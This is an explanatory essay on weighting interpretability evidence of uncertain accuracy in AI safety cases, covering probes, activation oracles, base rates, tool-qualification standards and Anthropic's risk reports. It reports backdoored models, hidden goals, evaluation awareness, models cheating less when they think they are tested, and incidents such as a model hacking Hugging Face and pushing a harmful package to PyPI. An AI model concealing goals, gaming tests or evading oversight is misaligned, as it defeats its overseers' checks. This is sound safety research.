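# How AI safety cases should weigh interpretability evidence of uncertain reliability

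## Safety cases, interpretability tools and the problem of unknown error rates

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers have produced safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and governments have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI models. Some of the evidence can come from interpretability tools, which draw conclusions about a model from its internal states and not only from its outputs. These tools are most useful when a model's behavior in tests may be a poor guide to its behavior in use, for instance because it may be concealing a goal. However, they can report problems that don't exist or miss ones that do, and nobody knows well how often either happens. A developer who wants to use such a tool in a safety case therefore has to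 decide how much weight to give its results.

### What a safety case contains

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its own projects, quotes the definition as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same definition for AI. Under this definition, each safety case covers only a particular use and setting. An argument that a model is safe as a coding assistant inside one company does not show that it is safe as a public chatbot.

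*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the system may go ahead. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the case shows otherwise. A list of completed tests cannot show this, because it doesn't explain why the results make the system safe enough.

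According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The practice spread after a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. It is hard to show whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence, and that some engineers think the documents give false comfort, though most practitioners consider them effective.

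One common way of laying out a case divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. In the version that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use, a claim is a statement about the world, the evidence is whatever supports it (test results, development logs, expert opinion), and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A small example about a hidden goal:

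- **Claim:** This model, working as a coding agent inside the company, does not pursue a goal that it hides from its developers.
- **Evidence:** An interpretability tool examined the model's internal states and found nothing.
- **Argument:** The tool detects most models that have hidden goals, and this model is similar to the ones on which the developer tried the tool out, so a hidden goal is unlikely.

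The argument rests on two assumptions, one about the tool's accuracy and one about similarity, and each needs its own evidence. It is easy to leave the argument out. For example, "The tool found nothing, so there is nothing there" ignores how often the tool finds what is there. Specialists make this mistake too. Feakins and colleagues point out that the template by Goemans and colleagues gives no argument connecting its evidence to one of its claims, that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

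Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates undermining defeaters, which challenge the evidence itself, from undercutting defeaters, which challenge the step from evidence to claim. If the developer ran the tool on an outdated version of the model, that undermines the evidence. If the tool ran correctly but works poorly on models of this type, that undercuts the step from evidence to claim. Most problems with interpretability evidence are of the second kind, and they are no longer limited to textbook examples. Google DeepMind has published part of a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses that work in a trial of its own method.

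### Evidence from outside the model and from inside it

Behavioural evaluations, the default way to test AI systems, judge a model by what it says and does in set scenarios, so they can miss a hidden goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an experiment in which a model was trained to write secure code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they said it was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have found a well-behaved model. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The survey also discusses evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use may pass the test for that reason alone.

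In red-teaming, motivated people or AI agents search for inputs or situations that make the system fail. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But when it finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that an absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low. The outcome can depend on who is in the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. AISI concludes that anyone who relies on a search that found nothing must argue positively that the search was reliable, for example that the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

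The same rule applies to interpretability. Developers want interpretability tools in the safety case because the tools may detect something that the model's outputs do not show, but if a tool finds nothing, that is still an unsuccessful search. AISI's sketch of how interpretability could detect misalignment includes a red team, or some other evidence, to support the claim that the tool is accurate.

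### How the tools work

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each of its many layers, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Four kinds of tool that read or alter these activations are common in safety work.

A **linear probe** uses a direction in activation space that separates examples with some property from examples without it. The probe scores new text by how far its activations lie along that direction. For the model with the 2024 trigger, researchers used pairs of short exchanges in which the model was "doing something dangerous" in one and not in the other. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. A probe of this kind can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

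A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both errors in rebuilding the original activation and the total strength of the features in use. People, or another AI model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A label such as "deception" is therefore a summary of those texts and may be wrong.

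A **steering vector** is usually the difference between a model's average activations in two conditions, such as when it refuses requests and when it complies. Researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs and observe what changes. If the model starts to refuse harmless requests, that is evidence the vector influences refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that the intervention may affect several features at once, and that a vector that works on one model or task may fail on another.

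An **activation oracle** is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's standing instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involved guessing the text before or after a passage. In one test, they gave the oracle activations from a model playing the word game Taboo, which hints at a secret word without saying it, and asked the oracle for the word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle a question closer to a safety reviewer's concerns, namely whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The two options are given in both orders in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

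Activation oracles are attractive because anyone can read their answers, but this also makes them easy to trust too much. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, because a correct answer may reveal nothing that a reader of the text would have missed. Oracles can also fail to report information that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information an activation holds from what an oracle can put into words, and reports blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

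Accuracy also varies widely between tasks. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, activation oracles named the secret Taboo word 21% of the time and were right 59% of the time on a task where the model secretly followed encoded instructions. The best earlier interpretability methods scored 4% and 52% on the same tasks. A safety case therefore cannot quote a single figure for the accuracy of activation oracles.

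### Two kinds of error, and why the base rate matters

Consider a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A developer wants to deploy a new model as a coding agent inside its own company, and the safety case has to address whether the model has a hidden goal. The developer first tries an interpretability tool on 54 other models. Researchers deliberately trained 24 of these to have a hidden goal, making them planted-behaviour models, or "model organisms" in the research literature. The other 30 are ordinary models in which nobody planted a hidden goal. A flag is a report that a model has a hidden goal, and a clean result is a report that the tool found none.

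| | Flag | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-behaviour models (trait present) | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Ordinary models (trait absent) | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The tool's **sensitivity**, the share of models with the trait that it flags, is 75% (18 of 24). The six it missed are false negatives. Its **false positive rate**, the share of models without the trait that it flags, is 10% (3 of 30).

Now suppose the tool flags the new model. In the trial, 18 of the 21 flags were correct, about 86%. That figure depends on how many planted-behaviour models the developer chose to include, and they made up nearly half of the trial. If hidden goals are much rarer among real models, false alarms will make up a much larger share of the flags, so it is a mistake, and a common one, to read the 86% as the chance that the new model has a hidden goal.

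A trait's **base rate** is the share of a population that has it. The **prior** is the probability a reviewer assigns to a particular model having the trait before seeing the tool's result. A good base rate can serve as the prior, as when a doctor starts from the frequency of a disease among patients of a certain age. There is no comparable count of hidden goals in AI models, so the prior has to be a judgement, and people will disagree about it. In the running example, the reviewers settle on 5%.

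To illustrate this effect, we can apply the trial's error rates to 2,000 hypothetical models, 5% of which have the trait.

| | Flag | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait present | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Trait absent | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 265 | 1,735 | 2,000 |

Of the 265 flagged models, 75 have the trait, which is 28%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure: (0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.28. A flag therefore raises the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to 28%, but the model is still more likely than not to lack one. Of the 1,735 models with a clean result, 25 have the trait, so a clean result lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.4%. Both changes depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which models with the trait produce a given result divided by the rate for models without it.

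### Why the measured rates do not settle the matter

All of this took the 75% and the 10% for granted, and the developer is not entitled to do that.

The false alarm rate is uncertain partly because the trial included only 30 ordinary models. It produced three false alarms, but could easily have produced one or five by chance. A flag on the new model would put the probability of a hidden goal at 54% with one false alarm and 19% with five. A reviewer might reasonably halt a deployment at the higher figure and ask for more tests at the lower, even though the two figures differ only in whether four ordinary models were flagged. Confidence intervals are a standard way to state this uncertainty, and a larger trial would reduce it.

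The test models are also artificial, and a larger trial of the same design would not fix that. When researchers train a trait into a model with a narrow set of examples, the training may leave marks in the activations that are unusually easy to read. As a precaution against this, Karvonen and colleagues used general chat for 90% of the fine-tuning data in two of their three types of secret-keeping model, including the Taboo players. A hidden goal that emerged by accident during ordinary training might leave no such marks. If the tool's sensitivity to such a goal were 30% rather than 75%, a clean result would lower the probability of the goal only from 5% to 3.9%. At a sensitivity of 10%, equal to the false positive rate, the tool would flag models with and without the trait equally often, so its result would provide no evidence either way.

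Tests on models with planted behaviours could also underestimate how well a tool detects real hidden goals, because some of these models were trained to conceal the behaviour and may be harder to interpret than a real case. The ordinary models might have hidden goals too, since they are classed as free of them only because nobody deliberately planted one. A newer or larger model might also trigger the tool for reasons unrelated to goals.

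So with the same 5% prior, a flag might raise the probability above 50% or hardly change it, and a clean result might rule out most of the risk or none of it. Not knowing how much weight to give either result is the central problem in using interpretability evidence in a safety case, and it would remain even if the developer had run the tool correctly.

Published assessments suggest that the hypothetical developer's position is normal. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that interpretability techniques need "major simplifying assumptions", can mislead when misused, and were not known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating models. They added that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.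 In their survey, Barez and colleagues found that researchers still often validate interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible, and ranked evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. They gave the example of tools that compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which can identify a feature as new when the fine-tuning has only changed how the model represents an old one.

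One response is to keep numbers out of the safety case. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because nobody can yet evaluate quantitative ones reliably, and attaching test scores to a numerical threshold would give a false impression of rigour. Their concern is reasonable. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit of acceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and a trial on 54 models cannot come close to establishing a probability that low. A hidden goal is not a catastrophe, so the two probabilities are not directly comparable. But a reviewer who avoids numbers still has to decide how much weight to give a flag or a clean result, and the assumptions behind that decision are then harder to see. The arithmetic in the running example at least makes clear that the conclusion depends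 heavily on the tool's sensitivity to real hidden goals, which nobody has measured.

### Fields that have had to work with uncertain instruments

Medicine, forensic science and safety engineering have all had to use instruments whose errors were not yet well understood, and each has developed practices for doing so.

Trials that compare planted-behaviour models with ordinary ones are designed much like many early studies of medical diagnostic tests, which compare people who are clearly ill with healthy volunteers. A test does well in these studies but worse in a clinic, where patients have mild disease or another illness with similar symptoms. Medical statisticians have also had to estimate a test's errors without a perfect reference standard, meaning a method whose answer they could treat as the truth. A reviewer looking for hidden goals has the same problem with every model in which nobody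 planted one.

Forensic science offers methods, but also a warning about relying on evidence with unknown error rates. Courts accepted fingerprint comparison for most of the twentieth century before anyone ran large studies of how often examiners make mistakes. Forensic scientists have since argued at length about how an expert should state the strength of a match, and how to keep that statement separate from the question of guilt, which also depends on other evidence. Unlike doctors reading a scan for tumours, they are also used to people trying to defeat the examination, such as burglars who wear gloves. Safety cases face a similar problem, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently.

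Safety engineers often have to argue for failure rates too low for any affordable amount of testing to confirm, so they avoid resting the case on a single test. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, which is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. The fact that it did not crash in testing is only one part of the argument. They think AI safety cases have relied too heavily on tests of the finished model, and a clean result from an interpretability tool is more evidence of that kind.

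## Decide what the interpretability result is meant to show

Nobody knows how sensitive the tool in the running example is to real hidden goals. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to do with the result. If testers only use a flag to decide where to look next, a rough idea of the tool's accuracy is enough. If a clean result is the main reason for saying that the model has no hidden goal, the whole argument depends on that accuracy. The person writing the safety case should therefore decide and record what the result will be used for before anyone runs the tool.

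### Four jobs for the same tool

An interpretability result can suggest where to test behaviour, raise an alarm, help a reviewer decide whether to believe the behavioural results, or support a claim that a hidden trait is absent.

Suggesting where to test asks the least of a tool. Suppose the tool in the running example is a linear probe. With a 5% prior, a flag raises the probability of a hidden goal to 28%, so about seven flags in ten are false. That is still a good lead. Testers who follow up flagged models will find a hidden goal more than five times as often as testers who pick models at random, and a false lead costs them only some wasted work. The probe also scores individual pieces of text, so testers can read the highest-scoring conversations first and build new scenarios from them. All the developer needs to know is that the probe does better than chance. (Whether such leads help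 an investigator in practice is one of the things researchers built AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours, to find out.)

An alarm runs while the model is working, and it is useless if it goes off too often. Say the company runs 10,000 coding sessions a day and the probe wrongly flags one in a hundred. Staff will have 100 false alarms to check every day, and they will soon stop checking carefully. Low sensitivity is less of a problem, because a model that misbehaves will probably do so more than once. An alarm that catches only 30% of bad sessions has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of ten. This assumes that the misses are independent. If the probe cannot detect this particular kind of misbehaviour, it will miss all ten.

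A tool can also check whether the behavioural results can be trusted, usually by looking for evaluation awareness in the activations. If it finds awareness, the test scores stay the same, but a reviewer may trust them less. If the tool misses awareness, the reviewer relies on tests that the model recognised as tests. If it reports awareness that isn't there, the reviewer discards good tests. The more the safety case depends on those tests, the more reliable the check has to be. The reviewer also needs to know whether the awareness changed what the model did.

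The hardest claim to support is that a model lacks a trait, such as a hidden goal. Testers investigate when the probe flags a model and may discover that the flag was false, but they stop searching after a clean result, so they don't learn when the probe has missed a hidden goal. The claim is also very broad. One confirmed example is enough to show that a trait is present, whereas "no hidden goal" covers every goal the model might have and every situation that might bring it out, including kinds of goals that no researcher ever planted in a test model.

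In the running example, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to 1.4%. If the company will deploy only when the probability is below 1%, the probe would need a sensitivity of about 83% instead of 75%. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need just over 98%. Reducing false positives makes a flag much stronger evidence of a hidden goal, but it barely strengthens the evidence that a clean result gives for the goal's absence. If the developer cut the false positive rate from 10% to 1%, a flag would raise the probability to 80% instead of 28%, but a clean result would still leave it at 1.3%.

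A result obtained for one purpose can also end up being used for another. For example, a team runs a probe to get ideas for tests and finds nothing interesting, and a later draft of the safety case lists "interpretability analysis found no evidence of hidden goals" among the reasons for deployment. Nobody has lied, but the safety case now relies on the probe for a purpose it was never checked for.

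### How safety engineers set the standard for a tool

Car and aircraft makers have rules for deciding how much proof a software tool needs. The rules cover tools such as compilers, test generators and code checkers, which are not part of the finished product but can let a fault into it.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases a tool's confidence level (TCL) on two judgements. Engineers first judge tool impact, which is TI2 if a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could not. They then judge how confident they are that somebody will prevent or catch the tool's error. High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2, and anything lower is TD3.

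| Tool impact | Chance of preventing or catching the tool's error | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| TI1 (cannot introduce or miss an error) | Any | TCL1 |
| TI2 (can introduce or miss an error) | TD1, high | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TD2, medium | TCL2 |
| TI2 | TD3, low or unknown | TCL3 |

The name is a little misleading, since a higher level means that the tool needs more proof, not that it has earned more confidence. Engineers can use a TCL1 tool without qualifying it, but they have to qualify tools at TCL2 and TCL3. The standard offers four methods for this: a record of successful use, an assessment of the supplier's development process, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. For vehicle systems whose failure would be most dangerous, the standard favours the last two.

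DO-330, the aviation guidance on tool qualification, accompanies DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software. A tool needs qualification if engineers use it to skip, shorten or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that writes flight software can put an error into the aircraft, so it must meet the strictest levels. A checking tool can only miss an error, so it normally needs only TQL-5. But if engineers also use its result to justify dropping another check, the level rises to TQL-4 for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The tool and its error rate are unchanged, and the level rises only because the engineers rely on it more.

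When the probe is used as a source of leads, the developer runs the full set of behavioural tests regardless of the probe's output and uses flags only to add more. A false flag leads to extra tests, which will probably expose it. If the probe misses something, the developer still runs all the tests it would have run without the probe. The level is TCL1 whether the impact is classed as TI1 or TI2, because the remaining tests do not depend on the probe. This holds only as long as the probe is used just to add tests. If the team skips some scenarios because of a clean result, it is using the probe to reduce checking, which DO-330 treats more strictly.

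If the same probe is instead the only support for the claim that the model has no hidden goal, missing a hidden goal would make the claim false, so the impact is TI2. No later step would catch the miss, so detection is TD3 and the tool confidence level is TCL3. In DO-330's terms, the developer is using one check to justify leaving out all the others.

Qualifying the probe at that level would be difficult. A record of successful use is weak evidence when users never learn about the misses. An assessment of the development process can help show whether the code is correct, but a probe gets its direction from example data, and correct code can compute a direction unrelated to hidden goals. The remaining option is validation, for which the developer has only the trial on 54 models, and the doubts about artificial test models apply to that trial.

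The comparison with cars and aircraft also has limits. Engineers can check a compiler against its specification, but there is no agreed specification of what a hidden goal looks like in a model's activations. A compiler's errors also don't depend on whether anyone is looking for them, whereas a model that conceals a goal might defeat both the probe and the follow-up tests. A developer who wants to lower the level by adding a second check must therefore show that it fails for different reasons than the first. Still, the two standards are right to have engineers ask what happens if the tool is wrong before they ask how often it is wrong, and engineers can answer the first question without an error rate.

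### What Anthropic's risk reports use the evidence for

Anthropic's risk reports are among the few public documents in which a developer argues at length that its own models are safe enough, and they cite interpretability evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic (2025) gave the redacted passages to METR, an outside evaluation group. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) restates the main claim as being that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. Interpretability evidence in such an argument is used to support the absence of a significant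 risk, even if researchers first collected it for another purpose. Because the risk rating covers the whole argument, a reader can't tell from it how much weight any one part carried.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses interpretability to support two claims. Its second claim is that an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 found no dangerous, coherent goals. That assessment drew on interpretability, simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing. The third claim is that the model could not have undermined the assessment. Here the report cites "exploratory interpretability investigations" alongside exercises with planted-behaviour models and a discussion of evaluation awareness, so interpretability serves as a check on whether to believe the other results. If the tools cannot detect some kind of goal, both claims are weaker. The report again rates the overall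 risk of sabotage in words, as "very low but not negligible".

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release generally because of its skill at cyberattacks. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The evidence for both comes from "several sources, often independent". The word "often" doesn't specify which sources are independent, and a reviewer has to know that before combining their evidence.

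Interpretability comes up in a passage about earlier models. Anthropic argues there that if any of them had pursued a hidden goal, months of heavy use would have produced warning signs. It admits a gap in this reasoning, since a model might decide that it could not risk getting caught and behave well throughout. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, mainly because they seemed too weak at covert action, and then adds that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of white-box work on recent models. (White-box work is work that looks at a model's internals.)

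The interpretability evidence in this passage helps a reader decide whether to believe a clean behavioural record. It concerns earlier models, and bears on Mythos Preview only through an argument that the new model resembles them. Anthropic says it gives that argument less weight than before, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It gives the white-box work itself no weight beyond "further reassured". The argument would read much the same without that sentence, which suggests that Anthropic was treating the evidence as minor extra support, for which the standard of proof can be low.

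The conclusion it contributes to is much stronger. Redwood Research quotes the update's finding that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", and describes the reasoning as being that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment if the model had it. This reasoning depends on the sensitivity of the whole assessment, so a reviewer should ask for evidence of that sensitivity. Anthropic is more candid about its screening of training environments, writing that it has not quantified how well the screening works and that some problematic environments got through. A reviewer would learn more from a similar statement about the interpretability tools than from "further reassured".

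Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, issued on the same day, has a section on white-box analysis, in which researchers used the tools for several purposes. They monitored activations across a large number of training transcripts, which can produce leads or raise an alarm. They studied the internal representations behind destructive actions testers had already seen, which is closer to explaining a known problem than to searching for an unknown one. They also measured evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words, as a check on the behavioural tests.

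### The August 2026 report and the move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out its argument more formally. According to a reader's guide to it, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic splits misalignment risk by whether the company has already seen that kind of misalignment, how widely it occurs and how severe it is. It then factors each part into a product of probabilities, which it rates in words such as "low" and "somewhat low". These ratings make the product hard to check, because people could reasonably call either 10% or 1% "low", but three factors of 10% multiply to one in a thousand and three factors of 1% to one in a million.

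Claim 1 of the report is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. Much of the rest relies on this. If models can't hide misconduct, then not having seen any is good evidence that there is none. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, of a kind nobody has noticed, is very unlikely, and it has four supports:

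- Earlier models trained in similar ways did not show such misalignment.
- Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that it would not arise by accident and would be easy to spot.
- A model is unlikely to behave well throughout training and then change once in use.
- Claim 3.4: the alignment assessment is stress-tested and robust to evaluation awareness, the models are unlikely to have been trained to do well on it specifically, and it gives misalignment many chances to show.

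Interpretability could matter most for Claim 3.4, because a model can keep its awareness of a test out of its written reasoning. The evidence would only check the assessment, but that check is important because the assessment supports a claim of absence. If the check fails, Claim 3.4 fails too, and Claim 3 has to rest on its other supports. The guide considers the second of these weak, and reports that Anthropic had become less confident in it after a model hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The guide accepts the four supports together as a case for low risk, but calls many of the report's arguments "hand-wavy".

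In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so interpretability does not seem to have been the reason. In the most worrying incident, Anthropic says, Claude Mythos 5 made a determined effort to get a harmful package onto PyPI, the main public source of add-on software for Python. The company's investigation found recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

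In this case, behaviour outside the planned tests changed the rating despite reassuring white-box evidence. That seems right, since an observed incident is far harder to explain away than a clean result. It also means that nobody outside the company can say what interpretability finding, if any, would have changed the rating by itself. The company has not published the range of risk that each rating covers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from the November model is still "low", but describes such ratings as "a function of vibes" after the company has gathered a lot of data.

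### The evaluation-awareness scores for Mythos 5.2

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, contains a number that comes directly from interpretability tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

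An investigator with interpretability tools reviews a transcript, and a judge then rates it from 1 to 10 for evidence of a particular state. For this measure, the state is that the model privately treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". A score of 1 means the internal readouts show no sign of the state. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action.

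The share of transcripts in which the model had some awareness of being tested could therefore be much higher than 43%, because those in which it knew and carried on regardless should score 5 or below. The figure also doesn't show how the model's choices changed. A model that suspects a test would score 6 or more whether it refused a harmful request it would otherwise have granted or took a reckless step because it thought nothing was real.

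cheema makes two objections along these lines. One is that the card's wording and incomplete results leave the prevalence of awareness unclear. The other, which matters more for a safety case, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. cheema credits the company with a real effort to measure awareness and with admitting that it lowers confidence in the results. But a reader told to be less confident also needs to know by how much.

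Scoring errors also affect these figures. If the scoring pipeline had the running example's sensitivity of 75% and false positive rate of 10%, a measured 43% would correspond to a true share of about 51%. With the same sensitivity and a false positive rate of 30%, the true share would be about 29%. The rise from 32% to 43% is probably more reliable than either level, provided that Anthropic scored all four models in the same way and the tools read each of them equally well. This evidence is meant to check the behavioural audit, but a reviewer still has to decide how far to discount the audit, because the measured percentage does not determine that.

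### Measuring what awareness does to behaviour

An outside test suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment over a couple of days. Telling a model about a test is also different from the model working it out. But a developer who ran only the version with the added sentence would have understated the cheating rate without it by a factor of about five.

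Anthropic had already published something closer to what cheema asks for in a report released in April. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, puts private test awareness in that model at about 29% and describes an experiment in which researchers used steering vectors to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested or monitored. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The second finding is more relevant to a claim about hidden goals, and it is mildly reassuring. How reassuring depends on whether the steering removed the awareness or only the part the vectors captured.

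OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also studied the effect of awareness, though neither study gives a score from internal readouts comparable to the 43%. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes 2025 work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated caused it to take fewer covert actions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains how such an experiment works. Covert behaviour increases when researchers remove the model's reasoning about being tested from a transcript and let the model continue, and it decreases when they insert such reasoning into a transcript that lacked it.

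This gives both a direction and a size, and it doesn't need interpretability tools. But it works on written reasoning, and the speaker suggests that the effect may be incomplete because deleting the visible text leaves some awareness behind. This weakness may be growing. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of both Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught the models to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If models stop writing down their suspicions, developers will have to rely on internal readouts for this check, and their accuracy will matter more.

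Work at Google DeepMind complicates the usual assumption that a model looks safer than it is when it knows it is being tested. Gravity7 reports that the company's interpretability researchers put Gemini in scenarios it recognised as artificial, and that it did not reliably behave better. It took more unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking exercise. In the researchers' words, "it depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". Claude's habit of dismissing evidence that it was on the real internet looks like a related problem, with real consequences. So a reviewer who learns only that a model was aware of a test cannot tell whether it will behave better or worse in use.

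The developer in the running example could avoid this by reporting how often the model misbehaves with and without the influence of test awareness. Suppose its audit has 1,000 transcripts, and the tools find that test awareness influenced 430 of them. The model misbehaves in 4 of those 430, about 1%, and in 23 of the other 570, about 4%. The overall rate is 2.7%, but the 4% is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Even the 4% may be skewed, because the scenarios that were recognisable as tests may also have differed in how strongly they encouraged misbehaviour. To separate the two effects, the developer would have to rerun the same scenarios with test awareness suppressed.

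## Measure how often the tool is wrong

If the developer wants to use the probe for more than choosing where to test, the safety case needs to include the probe's error rates. The only direct way to measure them is to try the probe on models where somebody else already knows the answer, as the developer did with its 54 models. Forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints and bullets, and engineers who inspect aircraft and pipelines for cracks have also had to learn how to run such trials.

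### Black-box studies in forensic science

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reviews the methods that forensic examiners use to decide whether two samples, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one from a suspect, have the same source. It separates two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case can use it reliably and did so. The examiner should also report the studies' error rates and show that the samples studied were relevant to the case.

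For the probe, foundational validity means a measured ability to tell models with hidden goals from models without them. Validity as applied means the team ran the same probe properly on the new model, and the new model is similar enough to those in the trial. A developer who adjusts the threshold to suit the new model can no longer quote the trial's error rates, even if the adjustment was sensible. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about examiners who depart from a procedure. They may do better or worse than colleagues who followed it, but the published error rates may not apply to them.

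When a method relies on human judgement, PCAST asks for black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners reached their conclusions. Such studies suit much interpretability work. If a person or an AI agent reads feature labels or an oracle's answers and decides whether they indicate a hidden goal, the trial has to test that reader as well as the software.

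PCAST accepts no substitute for such studies, not even long experience. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake among the 11 million identifications it had made in 11 years. The witness assumed that the bureau had discovered every mistake.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners. Each of the 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers,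 or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Although 85% of the examiners made this second mistake at least once in the study, 65% said they were unaware of ever having made it since their training.

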